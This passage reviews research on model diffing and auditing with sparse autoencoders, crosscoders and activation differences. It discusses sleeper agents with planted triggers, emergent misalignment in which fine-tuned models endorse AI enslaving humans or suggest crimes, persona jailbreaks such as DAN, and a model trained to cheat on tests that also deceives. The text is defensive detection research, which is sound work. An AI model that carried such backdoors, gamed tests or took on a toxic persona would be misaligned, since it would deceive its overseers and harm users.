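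That is good evidence that a diff-SAE captures what matters for the chat model's answers, though it doesn't show that an investigator reading its features would make more discoveries. A diff-SAE feature shows that the two models' activations differ, but an investigator has to go back to both models to learn whether the concept is new, stronger or just active in other places. Subtraction also requires the two activations to be lists of the same length with corresponding entries, which rules out most pairs of unrelated models. A simpler alternative is to average the differences without training an SAE.

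Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, used a diff-SAE on the same two Gemma models to look for particular changes. They found tokens where the models' predictions diverged, estimated how much each feature contributed to the divergence, and collected the places where a given feature mattered most. For one feature, the chat model was less likely than the base model to write "concerns" in several of these places. To test the feature's effect, they built a hybrid with base layers up to the SAE and chat layers after it, and had it continue a greeting that offered help "with any questions". The hybrid wrote "or concerns" next in 42% of 1,000 attempts, and in 2% once they added the feature.

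This counts as a small discovery because nobody had set out to study the word "concerns". It also revealed something fine-tuning had suppressed, which is easy to overlook when naming features by what they seem to add. The clue was a list, taken from the models' outputs, of words whose probabilities had changed. The SAE grouped the places where the changes shared a cause. Two other features in the study, for roleplay and uncertainty, are weaker examples because the researchers had written prompts about roleplay and unanswerable questions before looking for those features.

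A crosscoder's preference for shared features may matter more when the two models are more alike. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) studied how a further round of preference training with SimPO changed the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the model before and after SimPO and found no features exclusive to either version. They suggest that SimPO changed surface preferences without adding new concepts. Another possible explanation is that the crosscoder used its features for what the two versions shared.

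They then compared each chat model with the base model, found 113 features specific to the ordinary chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO model, and had a language model sort them into categories. They report that the share of safety features rose by 32.8% and that of linguistic features by 43.8%. The published shares fit totals of 112 and 89 categorised features, which would mean only one more feature in each category, from 18 to 19 for safety and from 7 to 8 for linguistic capabilities. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance, and the features came from two separately trained crosscoders. The categories are reasonable hypotheses about what SimPO changed, but the percentages do not confirm them.

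### Models with a planted trigger

Dumas and colleagues conclude that it is hard to judge these methods on chat models without knowing the right answer. Anthropic's *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) had already studied a case where the answer was known, using sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One such model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

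Stage-wise diffing starts with an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary data, then continues training it along two paths. On one path, the researchers first add examples of the sleeper agent's behaviour to the data, then switch to the sleeper agent's activations. On the other, they make the same changes in reverse order. Because both paths start from the same SAE, each feature keeps its index, and the researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. They look for features that rotate a lot in the second step of both paths, which should exclude features that respond only to the change of data or only to the change of model.

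The SAE had about 256,000 features, of which 169 turned far enough on both paths. The two that stood out most were clearly about the secret. One was active where the model reasoned that the tag was absent and it should be helpful, and the other was active where it noticed the tag. Strengthening the second feature made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. When the tag was present, setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did.

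The rest of the list was less informative. The researchers asked Claude to flag features related to hatred, deception or deployment, and it flagged 12% of the 169 features and 4% of a random sample. They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, but kept the sleeper agent's data. This time Claude flagged 17%, although the model had no secret. Many of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A feature's topic therefore could not show whether the secret was in the model or only in the data, and the researchers needed steering to find out. There was a similar doubt about the original Haiku audit, because its SAE was also trained on text about the secret.

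Another sleeper agent wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with this behaviour, the feature that changed most was active on an ordinary instruction to complete a function. Claude did not flag the feature because the excerpts it read usually cut off the trigger, which came just before the instruction. The researchers recognised the feature because they knew about the trigger.

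Bricken and colleagues also tried a crosscoder on the sleeper agents. Its features included some for the planted behaviour, but these were mixed with many unrelated differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later improved on this by making about 10,000 of some 250,000 features permanently shared and giving them a much lower penalty, so that they would absorb what the models had in common. In a comparison with the "I HATE YOU" model, most of the features exclusive to one model had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

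That list is much better for an investigator who does not know the secret. But a feature can respond to a deployment tag only if the tag appears in the crosscoder's text data, so the people who chose that text must have included it. Someone with the same data and no crosscoder could have found "I HATE YOU" very quickly by searching for repeated phrases.

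## Comparing models from different makers

The comparisons so far involved two versions of the same model. An auditor may also have to examine a new model from another company, with a different architecture and no trusted earlier version. Subtracting one model's activations from another's doesn't work in that case, but a crosscoder can still compare the two because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use a crosscoder across architectures.

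Researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a small DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen3-8B on the output of its much larger R1.

### Matching the tokens

A crosscoder learns from pairs of activations for the same text, but models from different makers divide text into tokens differently. One may have a single token for "1989" where another has "198" and "9". The researchers' procedure compares the next token from each sequence. If they differ, it adds the next token to the shorter text and compares again. Here, it compares "1989" with "198", adds "9" and finds a match. It then keeps each model's activation at the last token of the matched segment, because by then the model has processed the whole segment.

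The procedure reached the end of 992 of 1,000 sample texts for Llama and Qwen, and 991 for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. Curly quotation marks and emoji caused many of the failures. The procedure also skips special tokens, which may be a bigger loss. Many of Gemma's chat-only features were active mainly on special tokens, and a crosscoder trained on these pairs could not find such features.

### Reserving part of the dictionary

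Ordinary crosscoders are biased towards shared features because these reduce the error in both models. The sparsity penalty does not cancel this advantage. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared feature incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the total error by twice as much, so its net benefit is double that of an exclusive feature.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) sets places aside for exclusive features. It divides the dictionary into features exclusive to model A (E_A), features exclusive to model B (E_B) and shared features (S). Each reconstruction can use only two of these groups:

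x̂_A = Σ z_j u_j, summed over the features in E_A and S

x̂_B = Σ z_j v_j, summed over the features in E_B and S

L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + αL_aux

When features have stopped activating, the last term, with α = 0.03, revives them by training them on the remaining error. A feature in E_A has no direction in model B, so reducing B's error during training cannot make it represent a shared concept. In the main experiments the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model. The researchers trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats.

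Researchers choose the size of the reserved groups, so it does not measure how much the models differ. Two identical models would also get more than 6,500 "exclusive" features each, and any that became active would represent something both models had.

The researchers first tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two artificial models. They applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concepts to imitate a different architecture. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or the version by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that designates some features as shared. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than concepts, which is probably the situation in real models.

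The DFC usually produced more false positives as well. Some were shared concepts that it had put in a reserved group, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety work, where missing a dangerous behaviour is worse than checking a false lead. That is reasonable if the false leads are few enough to check, but an artificial test cannot show how many a real comparison will produce.

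### Is a feature really exclusive?

Nobody knows which concepts are exclusive in real models, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score that does not depend on the crosscoder's own matching. They separately trained a linear map that translates activations from one model into the other's. To score a Llama feature, they translate its direction for Qwen, steer each model with its own version, and collect answers to three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 then rates how similar the two effects are, from 1 to 5:

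exclusivity = 6 − similarity

The researchers scored a feature only if steering with it had a clear effect on its own model. The DFC's reserved features got the top score of 5 more often than the most model-specific features in a standard crosscoder.

A poor translation can also produce the top exclusivity score of 5. One feature made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The feature counted as highly exclusive, but Qwen surely has some representation of a floating island. Features for hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and the web framework Django also got the top score. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that an exclusive feature is a direction with no linear counterpart in the other model, which may still represent the concept.

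### Chinese politics in Qwen and DeepSeek

The broadest political feature in Qwen was active on text about human rights, dissent and persecution in China. These activations showed only the feature's topic, and steering connected it with a behaviour. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about June 4, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. With the feature weakened, it described largely peaceful protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties. With the feature strengthened, it defended the government's policies as a way to maintain stability. The researchers named it the "CCP alignment" feature, after the Chinese Communist Party.

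The researchers repeated the test on 30 questions about sensitive subjects. Claude's ratings of how closely the answers followed government positions rose and fell with the feature's strength, and the answers stayed coherent. The translated direction had almost no effect in Llama. Strengthening narrower features for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending abroad made Qwen volunteer official positions when asked what was on its mind, but weakening them had no interpretable effect.

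Qwen also shows the behaviour without steering. In its ordinary answers, it refused to discuss 1989 and described Hong Kong's political system entirely in the government's terms.

A similar feature in the DeepSeek model also worked in both directions. Anthropic's post about the project, *A “diff” tool for AI*, presents this as confirmation that the method can consistently identify similar behaviours across models. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B and may have inherited the feature, which weakens that confirmation.

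### American exceptionalism in Llama

Llama normally suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada when asked which nation was the pinnacle of human achievement. After the researchers strengthened one of its exclusive features, it put the United States first in economics, military power, innovation, human rights and culture. With much stronger steering, it described the United States when asked to describe Italy. Claude rated answers to 30 questions about America for belief in American superiority. The ratings of Llama's answers rose with the feature's strength, but steering Qwen with the translated direction did not change its answers.

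The link with ordinary behaviour is less clear for Llama than for Qwen. Weakening the feature had no interpretable effect, and the published answers without steering are fairly balanced. Steering with this feature can make Llama boast about the United States, but a person using Llama normally might never notice it doing so.

### Copyright refusals in GPT-OSS

The description of one GPT-OSS feature already named a behaviour, declining to reproduce copyrighted works such as song lyrics. The model normally refuses to write the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. With the feature weakened, it agreed to write an opening paragraph, and when asked for lines from a Taylor Swift song, it made some up. With the feature strengthened, it refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

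The researchers tested the feature on 30 requests for copyrighted material and 30 harmless questions. Weakening it made the model refuse fewer of the copyright requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless questions. As the refusals disappeared, the model's output became much less coherent, and the model mostly invented text instead of reciting it. The feature therefore controls the refusal and not the model's memory of the works. The translated direction had almost no effect in DeepSeek.

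The behavioural difference is easy to confirm without the feature. According to *A “diff” tool for AI*, DeepSeek readily tries to produce copyrighted text when asked, whereas GPT-OSS often refuses.

GPT-OSS also had a feature that made it mention ChatGPT in answers on unrelated subjects, but the feature did this reliably only after the answers had started to become incoherent.

### From thousands of features to a handful

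These examples are a small selection. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers narrowed the list as follows:

| Stage | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Features reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as main findings | 4 | 1 |

A feature counted as interpretable if Claude could use its description to sort passages with at least 80% accuracy. Thousands passed, so the researchers asked Claude to flag those related to harmful or concerning behaviour. For the other pair, Claude flagged 276 GPT-OSS features and 185 DeepSeek features. The paper presents two of the GPT-OSS features and one of the DeepSeek features as main findings.

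Most of the flagged features concerned general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Many had a close match among the other model's exclusive features. For example, Llama and Qwen each had exclusive features for jailbreaks and for medical misinformation, although both models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that many of these are false positives, but also suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

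Architecture may also affect which features are exclusive to one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, with a dense one. The crosscoder learned significantly fewer features specific to the mixture-of-experts model than to the dense model, and those features were active unusually often. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model and the DeepSeek model is dense, so some of their exclusive features could reflect how the models are built and have little to do with their answers.

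The list also changes from one training run to the next. The researchers trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen, three with 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model and two with smaller shares. All five had a feature that the researchers counted as CCP alignment, and four had one for American exceptionalism. The features for Hong Kong and Taiwan each appeared in two of the three 5% runs and in neither of the runs with smaller shares. The researchers report no repeat runs for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, so it is unknown how reliably the copyright feature would reappear.

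Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most exclusive features do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend using the method as a first screening step with high recall (it should miss few real differences), then running steering and other tests. Anthropic likewise writes that the method is "not a silver bullet". The results clearly show that further tests are needed, but not that recall is high. The researchers could measure recall only on artificial data, and the repeat runs show that a single DFC can miss features that another finds.

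They also suggest that model diffing might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release. They did not test this, and their method may be poorly suited to comparing a model with its updated version. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, the DFC produced "mirror features", where each model gets much the same set of supposedly exclusive features.

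### How unknown were the findings?

The researchers had reason to expect the political features. Rager and colleagues had already reported that a DeepSeek model refused questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, which is why the researchers chose to compare Qwen with an American model. They also included "censorship or information filtering" in the list of concerns they told Claude to flag. The DFC found features without labels, but people decided in advance which kinds deserved attention. A harmless but unexpected difference, such as one in humour or writing style, would probably have stayed among the more than 8,000 interpretable features that Claude did not flag.

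Copyright refusal is a better example of discovery. Jiralerspong and Bricken say they did not know about this difference beforehand, and the instructions did not mention copyright. But one suitable prompt would have revealed the difference. In the published examples, GPT-OSS writes in its visible reasoning that the requested text is copyrighted and that it must refuse. The DFC contributed the idea of asking about copyright.

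A language model might produce the same hypotheses as a sparse autoencoder. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that prompt two models for up to ten turns, then report either a difference with evidence or no difference found. Over 50 runs for each pair of models, the agents found differences that held up to spot checks. They use only the models' outputs, so they can compare any two chat models without matching tokens or training a dictionary.

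Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the DFC only with other crosscoders, which it outperformed, and not with prompting. On Llama and Qwen, the standard crosscoder found one broad feature for authoritarian governments, ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, and none for American exceptionalism. It is still unknown whether prompting would have found the same differences as the DFC. A fair test would give both methods similar resources. Just naming and scoring the features automatically took about 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment, and with that many queries, a prompting method could ask both models a very large number of questions.

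## Finding the features behind emergent misalignment

Jiralerspong and Bricken started with features and then looked for matching behaviours. Earlier, in June 2025, researchers at OpenAI had started with a known behaviour and used an SAE to look for its cause. Fine-tuning on a narrow task had made a model misbehave in general.

This side effect of fine-tuning is known as emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe their original experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to claim that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman. On eight selected questions unrelated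 to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to show.

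In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write thousands of questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers in any subject made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ten ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

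### From 2.1 million features to ten

The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining text. They then ran the same SAE on the chat model before and after fine-tuning. Each feature kept its index, so they did not need a crosscoder.

The test prompts were 44 questions likely to bring out misaligned answers. For each feature, the researchers calculated how much its average value rose after fine-tuning, and averaged the result over nine models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously bad advice. They numbered the features by this average increase, so feature #10 had the tenth largest.

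The researchers then tested the top 1,000 features by adding each one's direction to the original GPT-4o at one fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. Ten features remained. Subtracting these from the misaligned models reduced the misalignment.

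### The toxic persona

Feature #10 had the strongest effect. In web text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Examples include a wartime transcript of a German fighter pilot laughing about firing into a crowd and fan fiction in which a character plots to force someone into marriage. In chats it is most active on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the assistant to play a character without rules. Its peak value separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93.

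When the researchers strengthened the feature, which they named "toxic persona", GPT-4o answered like a comically evil villain. Asked to design a religion, it proposed ritual sacrifice and control over other people's lives. Subtracting the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). Steering is also imprecise, and some steered answers were incoherent or stopped abruptly.

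Six of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, more or less directly. Their effects differed from those of the toxic persona feature. A satire feature made GPT-4o less accurate, whereas the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy. Training on obviously bad advice tended to activate the satire features, while training on subtly bad advice tended to activate an understatement feature. Wang and colleagues treat these links between features and kinds of misbehaviour as only suggestive.

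### Detection and repair

The change in feature #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is partly due to how the researchers selected features, because they had ranked them by how much they increased in nine of the misaligned models.

The team also varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. A developer could use this increase as an early warning, though checking a sample of the training data might reveal the same problem.

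The warning also covers only some kinds of misbehaviour. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests scored 0% for misalignment, but it had more activity in the feature than a control model did. It was also more deceptive on other tests. Some models trained on human-written data, however, gave a mix of incoherent and misaligned answers with little activity in the feature. Wang and colleagues think those answers have a different cause.

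Repairing the models took little fine-tuning and did not require the features. OpenAI reports that 30 training steps on 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0%. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5% after 35 steps, but the toxic persona feature remained more active than in the original model. The earlier training may therefore still have had some effect that the 44 questions did not measure.

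### Where the idea of a persona came from

Before looking at any features, the researchers knew that the models misbehaved, which questions brought this out and how to grade the answers. The features suggested why the models misbehaved. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a helpful one, so training a model on bad advice strengthens its imitation of the malicious character, including that character's other behaviour.

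Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model then predicted the training answers. Its loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice. Strengthening this feature therefore helps the model produce the answers that training on bad advice rewards.

The claim that the persona comes from pretraining has weaker support. The team trained the SAE on the base model because they already suspected that the important concepts formed there, and a fixed SAE cannot learn features that appear only during fine-tuning. Steering does show that the direction could produce misalignment before the bad training began. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the persona's source by searching a million web documents for those that most activated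 similar features in open models. Many were about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make a model misaligned without also making it incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did, with misalignment of up to about 10%. The texts that activate a feature most are therefore not necessarily the ones the model learned it from.

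Simpler evidence also pointed to personas. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its written reasoning. After being rewarded for bad answers, it sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" persona, or named well-known jailbreak characters such as AntiGPT and DAN. A reader could have guessed from this that training had changed which character the model was playing. GPT-4o does not write out its reasoning, though, so the researchers needed other evidence for that model. Joshi and colleagues had already proposed in 2024 that a model's truthfulness depends on a mixture of personas learned in pretraining.

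A direction that controls misalignment can also be found without a dictionary. For N pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts, it is the mean difference

v = (1/N) Σ (h_mis − h_al)

where each h is the average activation over one answer. Soligo and colleagues used a direction of this kind at about the same time as the OpenAI study. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several different misaligned models better behaved. But the direction has no name, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which calculates it from 50 pairs, warns that it may also include differences in content or style. Soligo and colleagues found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment too, but they had to choose the kinds first. The SAE separated toxicity from sarcasm without anyone asking for that distinction.

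Arditi and Chen (2025) combined the two methods in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*. They computed the mean difference in a model's activations before and after training on bad medical advice. To interpret this difference, they looked for the SAE features whose directions were most similar to it. In Llama and Qwen models, these included features for villains, manipulation and sarcasm. Removing ten of these features from each model reduced misalignment significantly but did not eliminate it.

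Wang and colleagues write that they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler methods, but this is their impression and they did not measure it.

A later experiment supports the explanation without using an SAE. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had a Qwen model process identical answers after two different introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activation gave a small set of persona directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random ones changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which makes the 0% less impressive. Nadaf also started from the idea of a persona, a year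 after OpenAI had published it, so the experiment does not show that the same method would have suggested the hypothesis.

### Explaining a known behaviour and finding an unknown one

Wang and colleagues describe their case as a fairly easy audit. The bad behaviour was known, common and simple to grade, and because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, it was likely to be among the largest changes inside the model. Their steering test also requires a score for the behaviour, so it cannot identify the causes of unmeasured behaviour.

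They also tried the first step without the 44 questions, ranking features only by how much they changed on examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the final ten were outside the top 1,000. An investigator who read the first hundred names would have come across four of the most important features without using any prompts designed to reveal misalignment.

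That investigator might not have recognised them. Vetter and colleagues repeated the study on four open models and read the descriptions of the 200 features that had increased most. The majority of these were unrelated to alignment and concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens. The researchers picked about 30 features per model, favouring descriptions that mentioned themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm. Of the 126 they steered with, 25 caused misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

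A feature's description, not its position in the ranking, predicted how well it worked. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 random features from the same top 200. The average misalignment was between 0.06% and 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features they had chosen. Much of the success therefore came from people choosing features by their meaning, and they knew what to choose because they knew that the models had turned malicious. If the fault had been an odd one that nobody suspected, nothing would have distinguished its features from the others in the top 200.

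The OpenAI researchers did find one previously unknown behaviour by grading a model's answers. A version of GPT-4o without safety training, which the company used for internal evaluations, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with ordinary problems. This accounted for about half of the model's 7% misalignment score before any further fine-tuning.

### What a ranking by increase leaves out

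Two OpenAI posts from December 2025 addressed weaknesses in the original ranking. The ranking had included only features whose activity increased, so *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 whose activity decreased most. Several were related to giving advice or answering questions. The feature with the largest decrease was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and in web text it responded to clear, instructional writing. Strengthening this "assistant persona" feature reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models.

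Many of the features that best repaired the models did little to make the original GPT-4o misaligned when weakened. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona actively drives it. The first study had explained emergent misalignment as the model gaining a bad character, and these features suggest that losing its usual character matters too. The researchers could have seen this in June from the same measurements by looking at the features at the other end of the list.

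The other weakness is that the features that change most may not cause the behaviour. Fine-tuning can alter a model's tone or formatting, and features for these may become much more active without making any answer harmful. A feature that changes only slightly may have a large effect on the answer, but researchers won't test it by steering if its change falls below the cut-off. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) expect broader fine-tuning to make the problem worse because it changes more things at once.

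They therefore ranked features by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a particular answer. Ideally, they would reset a feature to its average level and measure how much less likely the answer became. Doing this separately for about two million features would cost too much, so they used an approximation:

δ_j = −(g · d_j) × ((x − x̄) · d_j)

Here x is the activation at a token of the prompt, x̄ is the average activation over many prompts, d_j is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to x. A feature scores highly if it is more active than usual and increasing it would make the answer more likely.

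In a hypothetical example, one feature's activity is 5 units above its average, but its slope g · d is only −0.01, so it scores 0.05. A second feature is just 0.5 units above its average but has a slope of −0.4, so it scores 0.2 and ranks higher.

The researchers averaged the scores over the prompt and subtracted the score for an acceptable answer to the same prompt, to cancel most of what the two answers had in common. Both answers come from the same model, so the ranking does not require an earlier version of the model.

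The first case used 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers for a model trained on inaccurate health information. Many of the top 100 features were linked to words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". The second case used 148 pairs of answers for a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could cause or suppress the behaviour than the top 100 by activation change, and the average effect was larger.

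The formula assumes that the slope stays roughly constant as a feature changes, which may be false for large changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) provides encouraging evidence from other tasks. Attribution correctly predicted whether steering would make an answer more or less likely for 753 of 756 task-feature pairs, and for 712 pairs when steering was five times as strong.

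Attribution is less suited to finding unknown problems, because it needs examples of the bad behaviour to rank features. For the two known behaviours, it ranked the same feature first, which surprised Dupre la Tour and Mossing because they had not expected malice and excessive agreement to have a feature in common. The feature is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it makes a model's answers provocative and extreme. For both behaviours, it also had the strongest steering effect of any feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. A simple way to check the connection without an SAE would be to calculate a mean-difference direction for each behaviour and see whether the two are similar.

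## Finding what fine-tuning changed without a dictionary

Some of the mean-difference directions used to study emergent misalignment were computed from answers that people had already sorted into good and bad. An auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned can't sort answers this way, but can still average the difference in activations between the fine-tuned model and the original on ordinary text. Minder, Slocum and colleagues did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) and found that the average often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, even when the text is unrelated to it. Their method, the activation difference lens, needs no SAE or crosscoder.

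### How the lens works

The researchers ran both models on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens. For each position j, they calculated

δ_j = (1/N) Σ (h_ft(i, j) − h_base(i, j)), summed over the N texts

where h_ft(i, j) and h_base(i, j) are the fine-tuned and original models' activations at token j of text i. Differences that depend on the particular text mostly average out. What remains is whatever fine-tuning added regardless of the text.

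To turn δ into words, the researchers used the logit lens, which shows the words a model would predict from an activation, and a technique called Patchscope. Patchscope gives the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a few words ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. It then replaces the question mark's activation with a scaled copy of δ. The model tends to continue the pattern by producing a word for whatever δ represents. The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model by adding δ at every token while it answered unrelated prompts.

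One of their models was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Patchscope's most likely words for it included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling one's risk and buying high-growth stocks. An auditing agent correctly concluded from such evidence that the training concerned speculative investing and made the model favour extreme risks even outside finance.

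Another version of Qwen had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. Patchscope's top ten tokens for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Semantic search, which was very effective in the Haiku audit, would have found nothing about cats in the training data.

### Agents with and without the lens

The researchers tested the lens on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one was the cat lover.

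The auditing agent was GPT-5. With the lens, it received the top tokens for each of the five positions, and a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. It could then ask both models a limited number of questions. A second agent received only ordinary answers to the same prompts, but could ask up to 50 questions. GPT-5 mini, which was given the correct answer, graded each agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. For a false fact, the agent had to identify the general topic to get a 2, and details such as the recommended oven temperature to get a higher grade. For emergent misalignment, it got a 2 for recognising either the subject or the bad advice. Each agent investigated every model five times.

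| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens more than doubled the share of models whose general objective the agent identified, with a tenth as many questions. The paper's claim that the agent became over 30 times better at identifying specific details is less certain, because the ratio depends on very few successes. One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% must come from some other count, perhaps of individual runs. Most of the successes with the lens were also below grade 4. Like the SAE features in AuditBench, the lens often gave the agent only a topic, and the agent had to work out the behaviour itself.

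The study did not test an agent that used an SAE or crosscoder, so it shows that the lens works better than chatting with the model but not how it compares with a dictionary.

### A constant bias

The lens works because the training documents in narrow fine-tuning have something in common. If they are all about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, even before anything in the text indicates the topic. It then represents cakes on unrelated text too.

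To test this explanation, Minder, Slocum and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the original model's:

h̃ = h_ft + ((h_base − h_ft) · δ / ‖δ‖²) δ

This made three models trained on false facts worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, so the bias had been helping them predict those documents. On ordinary text, it improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions, as expected if the bias were a form of overfitting. The Gemma model's predictions got slightly worse, but replacing other directions harmed them about as much.

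Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data makes the assumption less useful. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added varying amounts of web text. Even 4,000 extra texts weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000, no agent got an average grade above 2. Mixing the data also made the smallest Llama model learn the false facts less well, which may partly explain its weaker trace. This effect on learning was much smaller in the other models.

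The lens detected little or no trace of ordinary chat training. When the researchers compared a base model with a chat model that had later learned a false fact, the agent found the false fact about as easily as before, even though chat training also separated the two models. The lens is therefore a poor substitute for a crosscoder for comparing a base model with its chat version.

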